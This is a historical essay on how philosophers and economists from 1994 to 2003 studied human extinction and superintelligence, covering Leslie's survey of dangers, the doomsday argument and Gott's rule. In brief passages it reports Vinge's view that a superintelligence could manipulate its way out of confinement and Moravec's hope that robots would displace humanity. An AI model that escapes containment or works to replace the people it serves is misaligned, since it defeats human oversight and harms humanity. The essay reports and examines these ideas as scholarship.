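# Philosophers and Economists on Superintelligence and Human Extinction, 1994 to 2003

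## Who wrote about extinction and superintelligence, and what they started from

Between 1994 and 2003, a handful of academics began to study human extinction and the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. Three of them did most of the writing: John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph; Nick Bostrom, a doctoral student in philosophy at the London School of Economics who later moved to Yale and then Oxford; and Robin Hanson, an economist at Berkeley and later at George Mason University. They tried to estimate how likely humanity was to die out and from what causes, when computers might overtake the human brain, how such machines would affect wages and economic growth, and how important preventing extinction should be compared with other good causes.

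People worried about superintelligence and human extinction long before 1994. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computing, wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes his remark in a timeline of early ideas on the subject. Far fewer people had made the worry into an argument that a sceptic could dispute step by step. The main question about the work from 1994 to 2003 is what it takes to turn a worry into a claim that scholars can test.

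### Three careers

Leslie, born in 1940, was by far the most established of the three. He had read psychology and philosophy at Oxford, written advertising copy in London, and returned to Oxford for a thesis on why there is a world at all. His answer, which he still defends, is that the world exists because it is good that it should. In Lougheed's *An interview with John Leslie* (2025), he recalled how he became interested in extinction. The physicist Frank Tipler told him about the cosmologist Brandon Carter's doomsday argument, which holds that our place in the sequence of all humans should raise our estimate of the risk that the sequence will end soon. Leslie's first reaction was "What nonsense!", but Tipler showed him that the argument was not obviously wrong. Leslie already worked on the philosophy of cosmology, particularly on why the universe seems finely tuned for life, a question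 that also requires allowing for the fact that nobody observes a universe without observers. He summarised his case for a general academic readership in *The end is nigh* (1996), a month before his book on the subject came out.

Hanson worked in technical fields before he took up social science at the California Institute of Technology. His curriculum vitae, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists degrees in physics and the philosophy of science, five years of machine-learning research at Lockheed and four years of Bayesian statistics at NASA. When his essay on uploaded minds appeared in 1994, he was a research assistant at the institute, working on the design of institutions. He received his doctorate in 1998 by his own account, or in 1997 according to George Mason University's *Robin D Hanson*. He then spent two years at Berkeley on a health policy fellowship and joined George Mason in 1999, where his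 stated fields were health policy, regulation and political theory.

Bostrom was the youngest. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence at Gothenburg, philosophy and physics at Stockholm, and computational neuroscience at King's College London, then did a doctorate at the London School of Economics from 1996 to 2000. He lectured at Yale until 2002 and held a British Academy fellowship at Oxford from 2003. He wrote *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) while still a student and, according to Edge's *Nick Bostrom*, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association the same year. Transhumanists favour using technology to raise human capacities well beyond their present limits.

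The three knew at least some of one another's work. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), an essay on how philosophers could make themselves useful, Bostrom recommended two chapters of Leslie's book to anyone who thought the doomsday argument was easy to refute. He also praised Hanson's overview of why we see no alien civilisations. The table lists their main texts on extinction and machine intelligence, except reprints and short popular pieces.

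| Year | Author | Text | Where it appeared | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Hanson | *If Uploads Come First* | *Extropy* | A society of copied minds |
| 1996 | Leslie | *The end is nigh* | *Times Higher Education Supplement* | Threats and the doomsday argument, in brief |
| 1996 | Leslie | *The End of the World* | Routledge | The same at book length |
| 1997 | Bostrom | *Predictions from Philosophy?* | Author's website | Forecasting as a task for philosophers |
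| 1998 | Bostrom | *How Long Before Superintelligence?* | *International Journal of Futures Studies* | Dates for superhuman machines |
| 1998 | Hanson | *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* | Working paper | Wages and growth |
| 1998 | Hanson | *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* | Working paper | Past accelerations of growth |
| 1998 | Hanson | *The Great Filter* | Working paper | The silence of the sky |
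| 1998 | Hanson (editor) | *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* | *Extropy* | A debate in which Bostrom took part |
| 1999 | Bostrom | *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking* | *Mind* | Reply to critics |
| 2001 | Bostrom | *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* | *Synthese* | Paradoxes of the argument |
| 2002 | Bostrom | *Anthropic Bias* | Routledge | Reasoning from one's own existence |
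| 2002 | Bostrom | *Existential Risks* | *Journal of Evolution and Technology* | Threats to humanity's survival or potential |
| 2003 | Bostrom | *Are You Living In A Computer Simulation?* | *Philosophical Quarterly* | Simulated minds |
| 2003 | Bostrom | *When Machines Outsmart Humans* | *Futures* | Consequences of superintelligence |
| 2003 | Bostrom | *The Ethics of Superintelligent Machines* | Conference proceedings | The goals of such machines |
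| 2003 | Bostrom | *Astronomical Waste* | *Utilitas* | The value of a long future |

### What they inherited

These philosophers and economists got the idea that machines might design their own successors from I. J. Good, a statistician at Trinity College, Oxford, who published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on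 the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", so Good first described the danger as failing to build one, the opposite of the later worry.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, quoted Good's passage at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993 and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named that point the Singularity and thought all present models of the future would fail beyond it. He counted the physical extinction of humankind among the possible results. He did not believe that anyone could keep such a mind confined. He compared it to a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers and who, given years of his own time, would come up with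 helpful advice that also happened to set him free.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used the growth of computing power to forecast when machine minds would arrive, first in *Mind Children* (1988) and again in a book a decade later. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he compared what the retina does with computer programs that detect edges and motion, then scaled the result up to the whole brain. In *ANNOUNCEMENT* (March 1998), Bostrom sent a mailing list the abstract of Moravec's latest paper, in which Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s.

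These writers inherited a Cold War literature on nuclear war as a possible end of the species, including work by the journalist Jonathan Schell, the astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit. Leslie still put nuclear war first when he listed the dangers in 1996, noting that the Soviet Union had collapsed but its bombs remained. In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear of self-replicating technology to a mass audience with an article in *Wired* that urged researchers to give up the most dangerous work in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

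### Superintelligence and uploads

Bostrom's term "superintelligence" replaced Good's "ultraintelligent machine" and Vinge's "superhumanity". Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect far cleverer than even the most gifted people in nearly every area, from creative work in science to general wisdom and social skills. He left open whether it is conscious and what it is made of, which could be a computer, a network or cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they achieve things that no individual can, they are not intellects and do much worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation. Without that exclusion, a critic could have argued that superintelligence had existed since the first large firm. A chess program also fails the definition because it excels in only one field.

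An upload is a computer emulation of a particular human brain, close enough to reproduce that person's memories, skills and behaviour. Bostrom and Hanson envisaged scanning the connections between the brain's nerve cells in fine detail, then simulating them on a powerful computer. An upload running at ordinary speed thinks as the original person did and is no cleverer.

In a *FAQ* entry he posted to a mailing list, Bostrom (1998) used "weak superintelligence" to mean a human-like mind that runs much faster than a brain. An upload running at a thousand times normal speed would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Strong superintelligence would also be better in kind. To illustrate the difference, Bostrom used an example Vinge had given five years earlier: a dog's brain would not become a human one however much it was sped up. He admitted that the line between weak and strong may not be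 sharp. A fast copy of an ordinary person meets his general definition only if speed can make up for a lack of talent. It plainly can for some work, such as checking a long proof, but it is less clear whether a thousand years of mediocre physics would match the work of one Einstein.

### Degrees of belief, and how to revise them

The probabilities that these writers gave for human extinction are subjective, meaning that each is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1, given the evidence they have. A forecaster can check a 30 per cent chance of rain against thousands of past days, but there is no such record for human extinction, which has never happened and can happen only once. One way to define a degree of belief is by betting. Someone who believes a claim to degree 0.4 should think 40 pence a fair price for a ticket that pays a pound if the claim is true. The number means the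 same thing for extinction, even though it would be hard to collect on the ticket. Such a figure can be careless or well considered. Leslie started from a 5 per cent risk of extinction within five centuries, which he called a "guesstimate", and gave his reasons for it.

Degrees of belief also have to fit together. The figures for a claim and for its denial must add up to 1, and when new evidence comes in they should change according to Bayes's rule:

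posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a hypothesis before the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a woman in a windowless office thinks, from the morning's forecast, that there is a 0.2 chance of rain outside. Her odds on rain are 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. A colleague comes in with a wet umbrella. She would expect to see that with probability 0.6 on a rainy day and 0.02 on a dry day, when only something like a garden sprinkler could explain it. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.02 = 30, so her new odds are 30 to 4, and her degree of belief in rain should rise to 30/34, about 0.88.

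Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such days, 200 are rainy and 800 are dry. There are 120 wet umbrellas on the rainy days and 16 on the dry days, so 120 of the 136 wet umbrellas appear on rainy days.

If the office is in a desert town and the prior is 0.02, the same umbrella moves the odds of rain from 1 to 49 up to 30 to 49, a probability of about 0.38, so rain is still less likely than not. Two people can agree about the evidence and still reach very different conclusions because they started from different priors. Bostrom stressed that evidence shifts a belief when it is more probable on one hypothesis than on the other. It need not be surprising in itself. If the colleague had carried a wet umbrella just as often on dry days, the ratio would have been 1 and the woman would have learned nothing about the weather.

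### From a worry to a claim

Good's 1965 paper already had a definition, an argument and a forecast. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and nobody did. Vinge's forecast, which runs to the end of 2030, could fail in the same way. Forecasts of extinction are harder to check. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to check them, and if it survives, that is compatible with a risk of 5 or even 40 per cent. Scholars can still test the reasoning behind these estimates.

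Bostrom's 1997 essay has a good specimen, built on Hanson's idea of a "Great Filter", the improbable step or steps that keep nearly all lifeless planets from ever producing a species that colonises space. NASA had recently announced possible traces of life in a meteorite from Mars. Suppose, Bostrom said, that life really had arisen there independently. Then it must have arisen on a great many of the ten billion or so habitable planets in our galaxy. He added four premises:

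1. Primitive life has a significant chance of evolving into something with our level of technology.
2. If a civilisation at our level goes on prospering for a few hundred years, it will probably learn to build probes that copy themselves.
3. A civilisation with such probes can colonise space cheaply, at perhaps a tenth of the speed of light, and there is a significant chance that it will.
4. We would notice if the colonisers came past the Earth.

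Together these premises imply that we should have seen another civilisation. Because we have not, Bostrom concluded with a probability above 0.99 that life on Mars would show at least one premise to be false. Specialists can study each premise. Evolutionary biologists, for example, can look for steps in the history of life that took suspiciously long. The step from apes to civilised humans took only about two million years, which suggests that it was not very improbable.

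The second premise begins with "if", so all four premises could be true and the sky still be empty if civilisations regularly destroyed themselves before the few hundred years were up. A reader can find this gap because Bostrom numbered his premises. He was less sure of the numbers that such arguments produce, and largely agreed with critics who said that writers on alien civilisations had created a false sense of rigour by applying ordinary statistics to very little data.

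## John Leslie's 1996 survey of the ways humanity could die out

Bostrom's argument about life on Mars depended partly on whether civilisations like ours tend to destroy themselves. A year earlier, Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) had surveyed the ways ours might do so. Routledge advertised its opening two chapters, "War, Pollution, Disease" and "Other Dangers", as the first comprehensive survey of possible catastrophes. The doomsday argument, which Leslie defends in later chapters, can only increase a risk that a person already sees, so he first had to show that some risk existed.

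### Twenty-three dangers and four philosophies

Ronald Bracewell, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, copied out the whole list in *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), his review of the book in Times Higher Education. The table gives a shortened version.

| Group | Entries |
|---|---|
| Well recognised | Nuclear war; biological war; chemical war; loss of the ozone layer; greenhouse warming; pollution; disease |
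| Often overlooked, natural | Volcanoes; asteroids and comets; an ice age caused by an interstellar cloud; a nearby supernova; other huge explosions in space; breakdown of a complex system; something unknown |
| Often overlooked, man-made | Unwillingness to raise children; genetic engineering; nanotechnology; computers; failure of another technology that had become vital, perhaps in farming; a new big bang in a laboratory; an all-destroying phase transition; attack by extraterrestrials; something unknown |
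| From philosophy | Threats linked to religions; Schopenhauer's pessimism; negative utilitarianism; the prisoner's dilemma |

Leslie classifies some risks oddly, such as listing extraterrestrials among the man-made disasters. His two entries for "something unknown" are more sensible than they look, since anyone writing such a list in 1930 would have left out nuclear war.

Unwillingness to raise children could end the species without any disaster. *The Long View* (Reilly 1998), a review on a lawyer's own website, says Leslie claimed that humanity would be extinct by 2400 if it had Germany's birth rate. That date looks too early. German women were having about 1.3 children each, which makes each generation a little over three-fifths the size of the one before. By 2400, thirteen such generations would shrink the population from 5.7 billion in 1996 to roughly ten million.

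The philosophical entries in Leslie's list are beliefs and patterns of reasoning. Beliefs belong in the same list as comets if they affect whether people try to prevent the other disasters. Schopenhauer thought life so full of suffering that it would be better not to exist. Negative utilitarians give priority to reducing suffering, and painless extinction would end all human suffering. Leslie also objected to the doctrine that merely possible people have no right to be born, which he called a threat to survival, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers". In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two parties does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but if both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Leslie discusses this problem and nuclear revenge in his last chapter.

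### Ozone, a bubble in space and engineered germs

Leslie's survey includes ozone loss, which is known to occur when industrial gases attack the layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. People could protect their skin, but Leslie remarked in a February 1996 article that nobody can put sunburn cream on the world's plants and animals. He worried most about phytoplankton, the drifting microscopic plants that feed much of the life in the sea. He also noted that efforts to limit the gases were running into difficulties.

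Leslie had a good reason to think the damage from ozone loss would be worldwide, but he did not say how much of the plankton would have to die before people starved, or why nobody could live on what remained. The danger has also receded, because governments phased out most of the harmful gases under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and the ozone layer has begun to recover.

The phase transition is far more speculative, but if it happened it would certainly kill everyone. Leslie (2002), in *'Doom soon' scenarios*, explained that most physicists think scalar fields fill what we call empty space. Such a field has a strength at each point but no direction, so a compass needle cannot reveal it, and if its strength is the same everywhere, we would not notice it. The field may be metastable, like a ball resting in a hollow on a hillside that would roll down if knocked hard enough. An experiment at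 very high energy might disturb the field enough to change it at one tiny spot. The altered region would then grow at nearly the speed of light and change the properties of every atom it reached, killing even colonists in spaceships a few seconds after they first saw it.

As evidence, Leslie cited physicists' discussions of the possibility in their journals and a book in which Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, urged caution. He also acknowledged that cosmic rays collide with no ill effect at energies perhaps several million times higher than the accelerators of 2002 could reach, so only experiments above that level could be dangerous. In 1996 he reported that some physicists expected to reach such energies within two centuries. Reilly thought the danger was plainly imaginary. The discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 showed that at least one scalar field exists, but it did not settle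 whether the field is metastable.

Leslie was less convincing about quark matter, a substance that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. The usual reassurance was that cosmic rays would already have started such a disaster if it were possible. Leslie replied that cosmic rays would make only tiny lumps in the upper atmosphere, which might decay before they touched enough ordinary matter to grow. But physicists reviewing the safety of a new American collider in 1999 pointed out that cosmic rays also hit the Moon, which has no atmosphere and has survived.

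By 2002 Leslie considered biological warfare the most likely cause of early extinction. Genetic engineering had made it easy to design lethal organisms, he wrote, and a single bottle filled with tiny beads could yield as much virus as a large factory once did. He cited experiments going back to 1948 as evidence that a few aircraft spraying a disease such as smallpox could infect almost everybody in Britain. He warned that an attack might spread beyond its target because the attacker's own vaccines might fail, a country losing a war might accept the risk of killing everyone, or terrorists might carry out a threat to do so. A laboratory might also make such a germ by accident, as Australian researchers had recently done with a mousepox virus that killed every mouse it infected.

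Here too, the weak step is from a vast number of deaths to extinction. Leslie's example of a devastating epidemic was myxomatosis, which killed all but two in every thousand infected rabbits when it first reached Australia. If an equally deadly disease had infected everyone alive in 1996, more than eleven million people would have survived. In his critical notice *John Leslie, The End Of The World*, the philosopher Quentin Smith (1998) cites research on genes that protect some people against AIDS, and such variation is a reason to expect survivors. An enemy might release several diseases at once, or the survivors might fail to recover, but each possibility needs its own evidence.

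### Four dangers from computers

Bracewell's copy of the list has one line on disasters connected with computers. In the February article, Leslie wrote seven sentences about them, describing four dangers with little in common.

Computers help to control nuclear weapons, to a degree that governments keep secret. A fault or a false alarm at a bad moment could be dangerous even if the machine had no intelligence. Leslie had looked into the record of such failures. In a review of *The End of the World*, the Canadian book-trade magazine *Quill and Quire* singled out his material on false alarms in military detection systems as detailed and up to date.

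Leslie also thought that the computer-run information systems on which societies increasingly depend might break down catastrophically. In reply to a criticism from Smith, he cited press reports about the year-2000 problem, the fear that programs which stored years as two digits would fail when 1999 ended. In the most extreme forecasts, 45,000 mainframes would crash and whole societies would come to a halt. The US Defense Department had warned that some weapon systems could run out of control. The date passed with only minor faults. Apart from the runaway weapons, these forecasts fell well short of extinction, since humanity would survive without working computers.

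The remaining two dangers involve machines more intelligent than people. Leslie wrote that researchers in artificial intelligence often expect computers to overtake humans during the coming century, but he gave no date of his own. Several of them had suggested that it might then be good for computers to replace every human being, and at least one expert had announced that he was working towards this.

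Leslie did not name the expert, but Moravec was the best-known holder of such views. Platt (1995) reported in *Superhumanism*, a *Wired* article, that Moravec expected robots to match human intelligence by 2040 and then displace people as the dominant form of life. Moravec thought this both inevitable and desirable. He believed the robots would preserve humanity by keeping values taken from their makers and simulating human civilisation in extraordinary detail. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, in The New Atlantis, describes a similar future in which people disappear partly by turning themselves into machines and partly by losing an evolutionary competition with them, though a few might live on in reservations.

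Most of the dangers in Leslie's catalogue are accidents, natural disasters and wars that almost everyone would want to prevent, but some of the people building computer technology wanted it to replace humans. Leslie kept only this computer danger when he shortened his list for the abstract of *Risking human extinction* (Leslie 1999), which mentions "computers replacing humans entirely, as some people think would be desirable".

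### Why replacement might be a catastrophe

Those who welcomed replacement argued that computers could be smarter, happier and longer-lived than people. Leslie suspected bad philosophy. In his view it was far from clear that computers, however smart, would ever be truly conscious, and without consciousness they could not have lives worth living. His argument runs as follows:

1. A life is worth living only if the one who lives it is conscious.
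2. A computer might be far more intelligent than any person without being conscious.
3. If such computers replaced everyone, the world might therefore contain no lives worth living, whatever the computers achieved.

Anyone can test whether a machine is smarter than a person by giving it problems to solve. It is harder to establish whether the machine is happy, because a machine that feels nothing is not happy, however cheerful its answers are. A long existence is also no better for such a machine than a short one. Two of the three promised benefits, happiness and long life, therefore depend on machines being conscious, which Leslie doubted.

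Leslie did not have to prove that machines cannot be conscious, because if humans died out and the computers turned out to feel nothing, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Someone who thought the computers had an even chance of being conscious, and let them replace humanity, would be risking every worthwhile future life on those odds.

*Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* includes the common reply that if a machine behaves as intelligently as a person, we have the same evidence that it is conscious as we have for other people. But we also know that other people have brains like our own, while a computer may produce the same answers by different means. The reply is therefore stronger for an upload than for a machine of unfamiliar design.

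Leslie's objection applies only to machines that are not conscious. He may have minded conscious successors much less. In Reilly's summary, the long galactic future Leslie hoped for could belong to human beings or to "conscious entities" they had made.

### Computers compared with nanotechnology

Leslie put computers ahead of nanotechnology because he expected them to become dangerous sooner. He described nanotechnology as using very tiny machines that carry miniature computers and can make all sorts of things, including more of themselves. If these machines copied themselves uncontrollably, they might choke out everything else, which he called the "grey goo calamity". He thought this was probably another two or three centuries away, whereas full-sized computers posed "the main threat in the near future".

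In that phrase, Leslie was probably comparing full-sized computers with miniature ones, since he wrote it directly after the passage on grey goo. Out of context, it can be read as ranking computers above nuclear war. He chose pollution, biological warfare and the phase transition as the three routes to extinction in his 2002 article, and left out computers. The abstract of *The Risk that Humans Will Soon Be Extinct*, his later restatement of the case, names only germ warfare and environmental collapse.

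Leslie's claim about the near future is easiest to defend for nuclear command systems and fragile information networks, two dangers that already existed in 1996 and do not depend on computers overtaking people. For the danger of computers overtaking people, he relied on what researchers expected.

### What reviewers made of the survey

Routledge reprinted Leslie's book twice in 1996, and at least five philosophy journals reviewed it. Bracewell, an electrical engineer, gave the survey its fullest praise. He called its two chapters "a substantial resource", with enough references for readers to follow up each danger, and thought Leslie was good at showing the darker side of risks that seem minor. He raised the obvious doubt about pollution, that people in the emptier parts of the world would surely survive it, and gave Leslie's answer that some of its effects are global. He also complained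 that Leslie never combined the separate risks mathematically. Despite his background, he did not comment on the computer entry.

Smith checked some of the entries against scientific work, including articles on nuclear winter, accidental nuclear war and Chernobyl. Other philosophers concentrated on the later chapters. Tännsjö (1997), in *Doom soon?*, sympathised with the book's main thrust and did not criticise the survey. His two criticisms were that the doomsday argument was unconvincing and that Leslie had neglected a well-known paradox about the value of very large populations. Mark Greenberg's review in the London Review of Books, *Apocalypse not just now*, was about the doomsday argument. He wrote that the book's most interesting questions were about how people go wrong in reasoning about probability. Leslie had put the doomsday argument in the same book as his evidence, and it drew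 most of the attention that philosophers might have given to the dangers.

Reviewers outside academia disagreed about the survey. *Quill and Quire*'s critic found it the most accessible part of a difficult book. Reilly preferred the chapters on ethics and complained that Leslie had piled up his scenarios "without much attention to order or plausibility".

The book's standing later rose among people who studied the subject. Bostrom (2009) counted it among "three serious books and one major paper" on existential risk in recent years. In their edited collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) thanked Leslie for getting them interested in extreme risk many years before.

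### No definition, no ranking

*Ripples on the great sea of life* (Beard and Torres, 2020), a history of the field, dates the study of existential risk from Bostrom's formal definition of the term, published six years after Leslie's book. Leslie had no definition to separate extinction from the collapse of civilisation, and his examples reflect this. Myxomatosis and the year-2000 forecasts are evidence of how badly things could go for a society, but they do not show that everyone would die. Bracewell went further and described famines and epidemics as "mini-extinctions", then urged readers to worry about those and population growth instead. A clear distinction between many people dying and everyone dying would have made it harder to change the subject in this way.

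If conscious computers took over and flourished, the human species would be extinct, but intelligent life from Earth would survive. Bostrom's definition refers to intelligent life, so such computers could count as survivors. Leslie's catalogue leaves open whether their takeover would be a disaster.

Reilly's complaint about order is also fair. In the February article Leslie moved from familiar dangers to exotic ones, which is convenient for readers but doesn't help a government with money for only one programme choose between ozone, germs and computers. His 2002 judgement that biological warfare was the most likely cause shows that he was willing to rank at least some of the dangers. The abstract of Bostrom's *Existential Risks* indicates priorities more clearly by singling out nanotechnology and machine intelligence as sources of unprecedented risk.

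In the entry on computers, Leslie mentioned the expert who hoped to replace humanity and added that the computers "might soon be working towards it themselves", but he did not explain in the article why they would. For germs, he had described failed vaccines, desperate governments and laboratory accidents, each of which someone could try to prevent. He did not describe how a machine might become dangerous because well-meaning makers gave it the wrong goal, so a reader who took the warning seriously would not have known what to guard against.

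## The doomsday argument and how it reached the public

Leslie used his survey of dangers to set a rough starting probability for Doom Soon, his name for the hypothesis that humankind will die out within the next few centuries. He then raised that probability with the doomsday argument, which relies on an estimate of how many people have been born so far and a rule for reasoning about one's own place among them, not on information about germs, ozone or computers. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Bostrom reports that most people hearing the argument for the first time think something must be wrong with it, while a small minority find it obviously right.

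### Two urns

Bostrom explains the reasoning with two urns that look exactly alike. One contains ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other a million balls, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. A man who does not know which is which tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, draws a ball at random and finds that it is number 7. Bayes's rule gives the probability that he chose the small urn:

1. Before he looks at the ball, the odds are even, 1 to 1.
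2. The chance of drawing number 7 is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one.
3. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/10 divided by 1/1,000,000, or 100,000.
4. The odds on the small urn are now 100,000 to 1, a probability of 99.999 per cent.

Any ball from 1 to 10 would have moved the odds by the same amount as 7 did, and any higher number would have proved that he had the large urn.

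A single number can be evidence of the size of the group it comes from. In *German Tanks, Traffic Wardens, and the End of the World*, the cosmologist Peter Coles, writing as telescoper (2014), recalls a talk in which he described a visitor to a city whose traffic wardens wear consecutive numbers. The visitor meets warden 347. Most of the audience said he could infer only that there were at least 347 wardens. But if the choice is between a thousand wardens and a million, the meeting favours a thousand, because 347 would be a surprisingly low number among a million. In the Second World War the Allies used this kind of reasoning to estimate German tank production from serial numbers on captured tanks, often more accurately than by conventional intelligence. Coles accepts the inference about wardens but rejects the doomsday argument, so the dispute is about whether the same reasoning applies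 to people.

The coin made the two urns equally likely at the start. *The Long View* describes another of Leslie's examples, a lottery in which the starting odds are far from even. A woman who has entered thinks it 98 per cent likely that there are 1,000 tickets and 2 per cent likely that there are only ten. Her ticket then comes out among the first three. The chance of that is 3 in 10 with ten tickets and 3 in 1,000 with a thousand, so the result is 100 times as likely in the small lottery. Her odds on the small lottery should therefore rise from 2:98 to 200:98, a probability of 67 per cent.

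### From balls to people

In the doomsday argument, the number on the ball becomes a person's birth rank, meaning their position in the order in which all humans are born. About 60 billion people have been born so far, so anyone alive today has a rank of roughly 60 billion. Bostrom's standard example has two hypotheses about how many humans there will ever be. If doom comes soon, the total is 200 billion. If it comes late, after people have spread through the galaxy, the total is 200 trillion. Suppose that someone has studied the known dangers and puts the probability of Doom Soon at 1 per cent:

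- The prior odds on Doom Soon are 1 to 99.
- The chance of having any particular birth rank up to 200 billion is 1 in 200 billion if doom comes soon, and 1 in 200 trillion if it comes late.
- The likelihood ratio is 200 trillion / 200 billion = 1,000.
- The posterior odds are 1,000 to 99, and the probability of Doom Soon is 1,000/1,099, about 91 per cent.

The likelihood ratio stays at 1,000 whatever the person believed at the start, but the result depends heavily on that starting belief.

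| Probability of Doom Soon before considering birth rank | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 91 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 98 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 99.9 per cent |

Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, rejects the argument but accepts its arithmetic, in which the posterior probability of doom is close to certainty unless the prior is around one in a thousand or less. Someone with excellent reasons to think humanity safe could therefore accept the argument and remain calm. Leslie insisted that the argument only shifts probabilities. Governments could also still reduce the risk. If they did enough about germs and bombs to cut the prior from 1 to 0.1 per cent, the posterior in this example would fall from 91 to 50 per cent.

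With just two hypotheses, the shift looks more dramatic than it would if every total were allowed. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, let the total number of humans, N, take any value and derived a general formula. For every N at least as large as the number born so far,

posterior probability of N ∝ prior probability of N × 1/N

A future with twice as many people therefore loses half its weight relative to the smaller one. Kopf and colleagues also asked when this makes a practical difference. Suppose the prior probability of a total of N people falls in proportion to 1/N^s, up to some enormous limit. If s is above 2, one would expect an early end from the prior alone. If s is below 1, very large totals remain so probable after the correction that the expected future is still long. The doomsday argument changes the expected future from long to short only when s is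 between 1 and 2.

The doomsday argument concerns how many people will ever live, and it gives a date for extinction only when combined with assumptions about population. *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument*, by Bostrom, pairs a total of 200 billion people with extinction in the next century. These are inconsistent, because another 140 billion people would have to be born first, which would take more than nine centuries at 150 million births a year. A total of 200 billion is also compatible with a very long future for a small population. Carter allowed for this in *Anthropic principle in cosmology* (2004), where he wrote that our numbers will either collapse fairly soon in some catastrophe or decline gradually, and that the decline must start even sooner but could last much longer.

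### Reasoning as if drawn at random

Living people were not drawn from an urn, so applying the urn argument to them requires a separate premise. This premise is that if N humans ever live, the chance that a given person has any particular birth rank is 1/N. Leslie wrote informally that, without evidence to the contrary, one should prefer to think of one's position as "fairly typical rather than highly untypical". He supported this with an imaginary universe in which 100,000 technological civilisations of about the same size arise. If everybody in that universe believed they lived in the earliest civilisation, only about one person in 100,000 would be right.

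Bostrom turned Leslie's preference for the typical into the self-sampling assumption, the rule that one should reason as if one were randomly drawn from a set of observers, called one's reference class. In this version of the argument, the reference class contains all humans, past, present and future. Kopf and colleagues point out that the calculation only requires a person's birth order to be random. Their language or profession can be unusual, provided it is not correlated with birth order.

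To make the assumption plausible, Bostrom's primer describes a hundred people in a hundred closed cubicles, ninety blue on the outside and ten red. Each person has to bet on the colour of their own cubicle. If they all reason as if they were random members of the group, they bet on blue, and ninety win. If they toss coins instead, about fifty win.

Bostrom then changes the story so that the number of people is uncertain too. The cubicles are now numbered 1 to 100, and God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates a person in every cubicle, and on tails only in the first ten. Bostrom says that someone who wakes up in a cubicle and has not seen its number should think heads and tails equally likely. She then opens the door and finds she is in number 7. She was certain to be in one of the first ten cubicles on tails, but had only a one in ten chance of it on heads, so tails is now ten times as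 likely as heads, again a probability of about 91 per cent. This case is closer to the human one than the urns are, because the coin decides how many people there will be and nobody picks her out of an existing crowd.

In the cubicle thought experiment, the woman in cubicle 7 could spend a minute wondering about her number before she opened the door. By contrast, no one has ever known the risks of nuclear war while having no idea of their place in human history. Bostrom tried to describe a situation in which someone has all our evidence about the dangers except their birth rank, so that a sceptic could say what they would have believed in that situation. He could not find one that worked, and called this a loose end that people without the doomsayer's intuitions may gladly cling to.

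Leslie's figures also show how little the argument depends on exact population estimates. In 1990 he wrote that up to about 30 per cent of all humans born so far might be alive at that moment. By 1996 he preferred one in ten, which agrees better with 60 billion births. On either figure, someone alive now is fairly ordinary if the species ends soon. But if people colonise the galaxy, Leslie thought that perhaps fewer than one in ten million humans would have lived when we do.

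### Gott's rule

J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, thought of a related argument on holiday in 1969, when he visited the eight-year-old Berlin Wall and wondered how long it would last. He explained his reasoning to New Scientist readers in *A grim reckoning* (Gott, 1997). He had not come to see the wall go up or come down, so he assumed that his visit fell at a random moment in its existence. This gave him a 50 per cent chance of seeing it in the middle half of its life, after the first quarter and before the last. The wall's remaining life would be three times its age at the start of that period and a third of its age at the end. Gott therefore told a friend that the wall had an even chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years, and it came down twenty years later.

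He published the general rule in Nature, as Gott (1993), *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, and replaced 50 per cent with the 95 per cent that scientists usually require. Copernicus had removed the Earth from the centre of the universe, and Gott's "Copernican principle" is that our position is unlikely to be special, in time as well as in space. The derivation is short. Let f be the fraction of a thing's total life that has passed when someone observes it:

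1. If the moment of observation is random, f is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1.
2. There is therefore a 95 per cent chance that f is between 0.025 and 0.975.
3. The future is (1 − f)/f times as long as the past.
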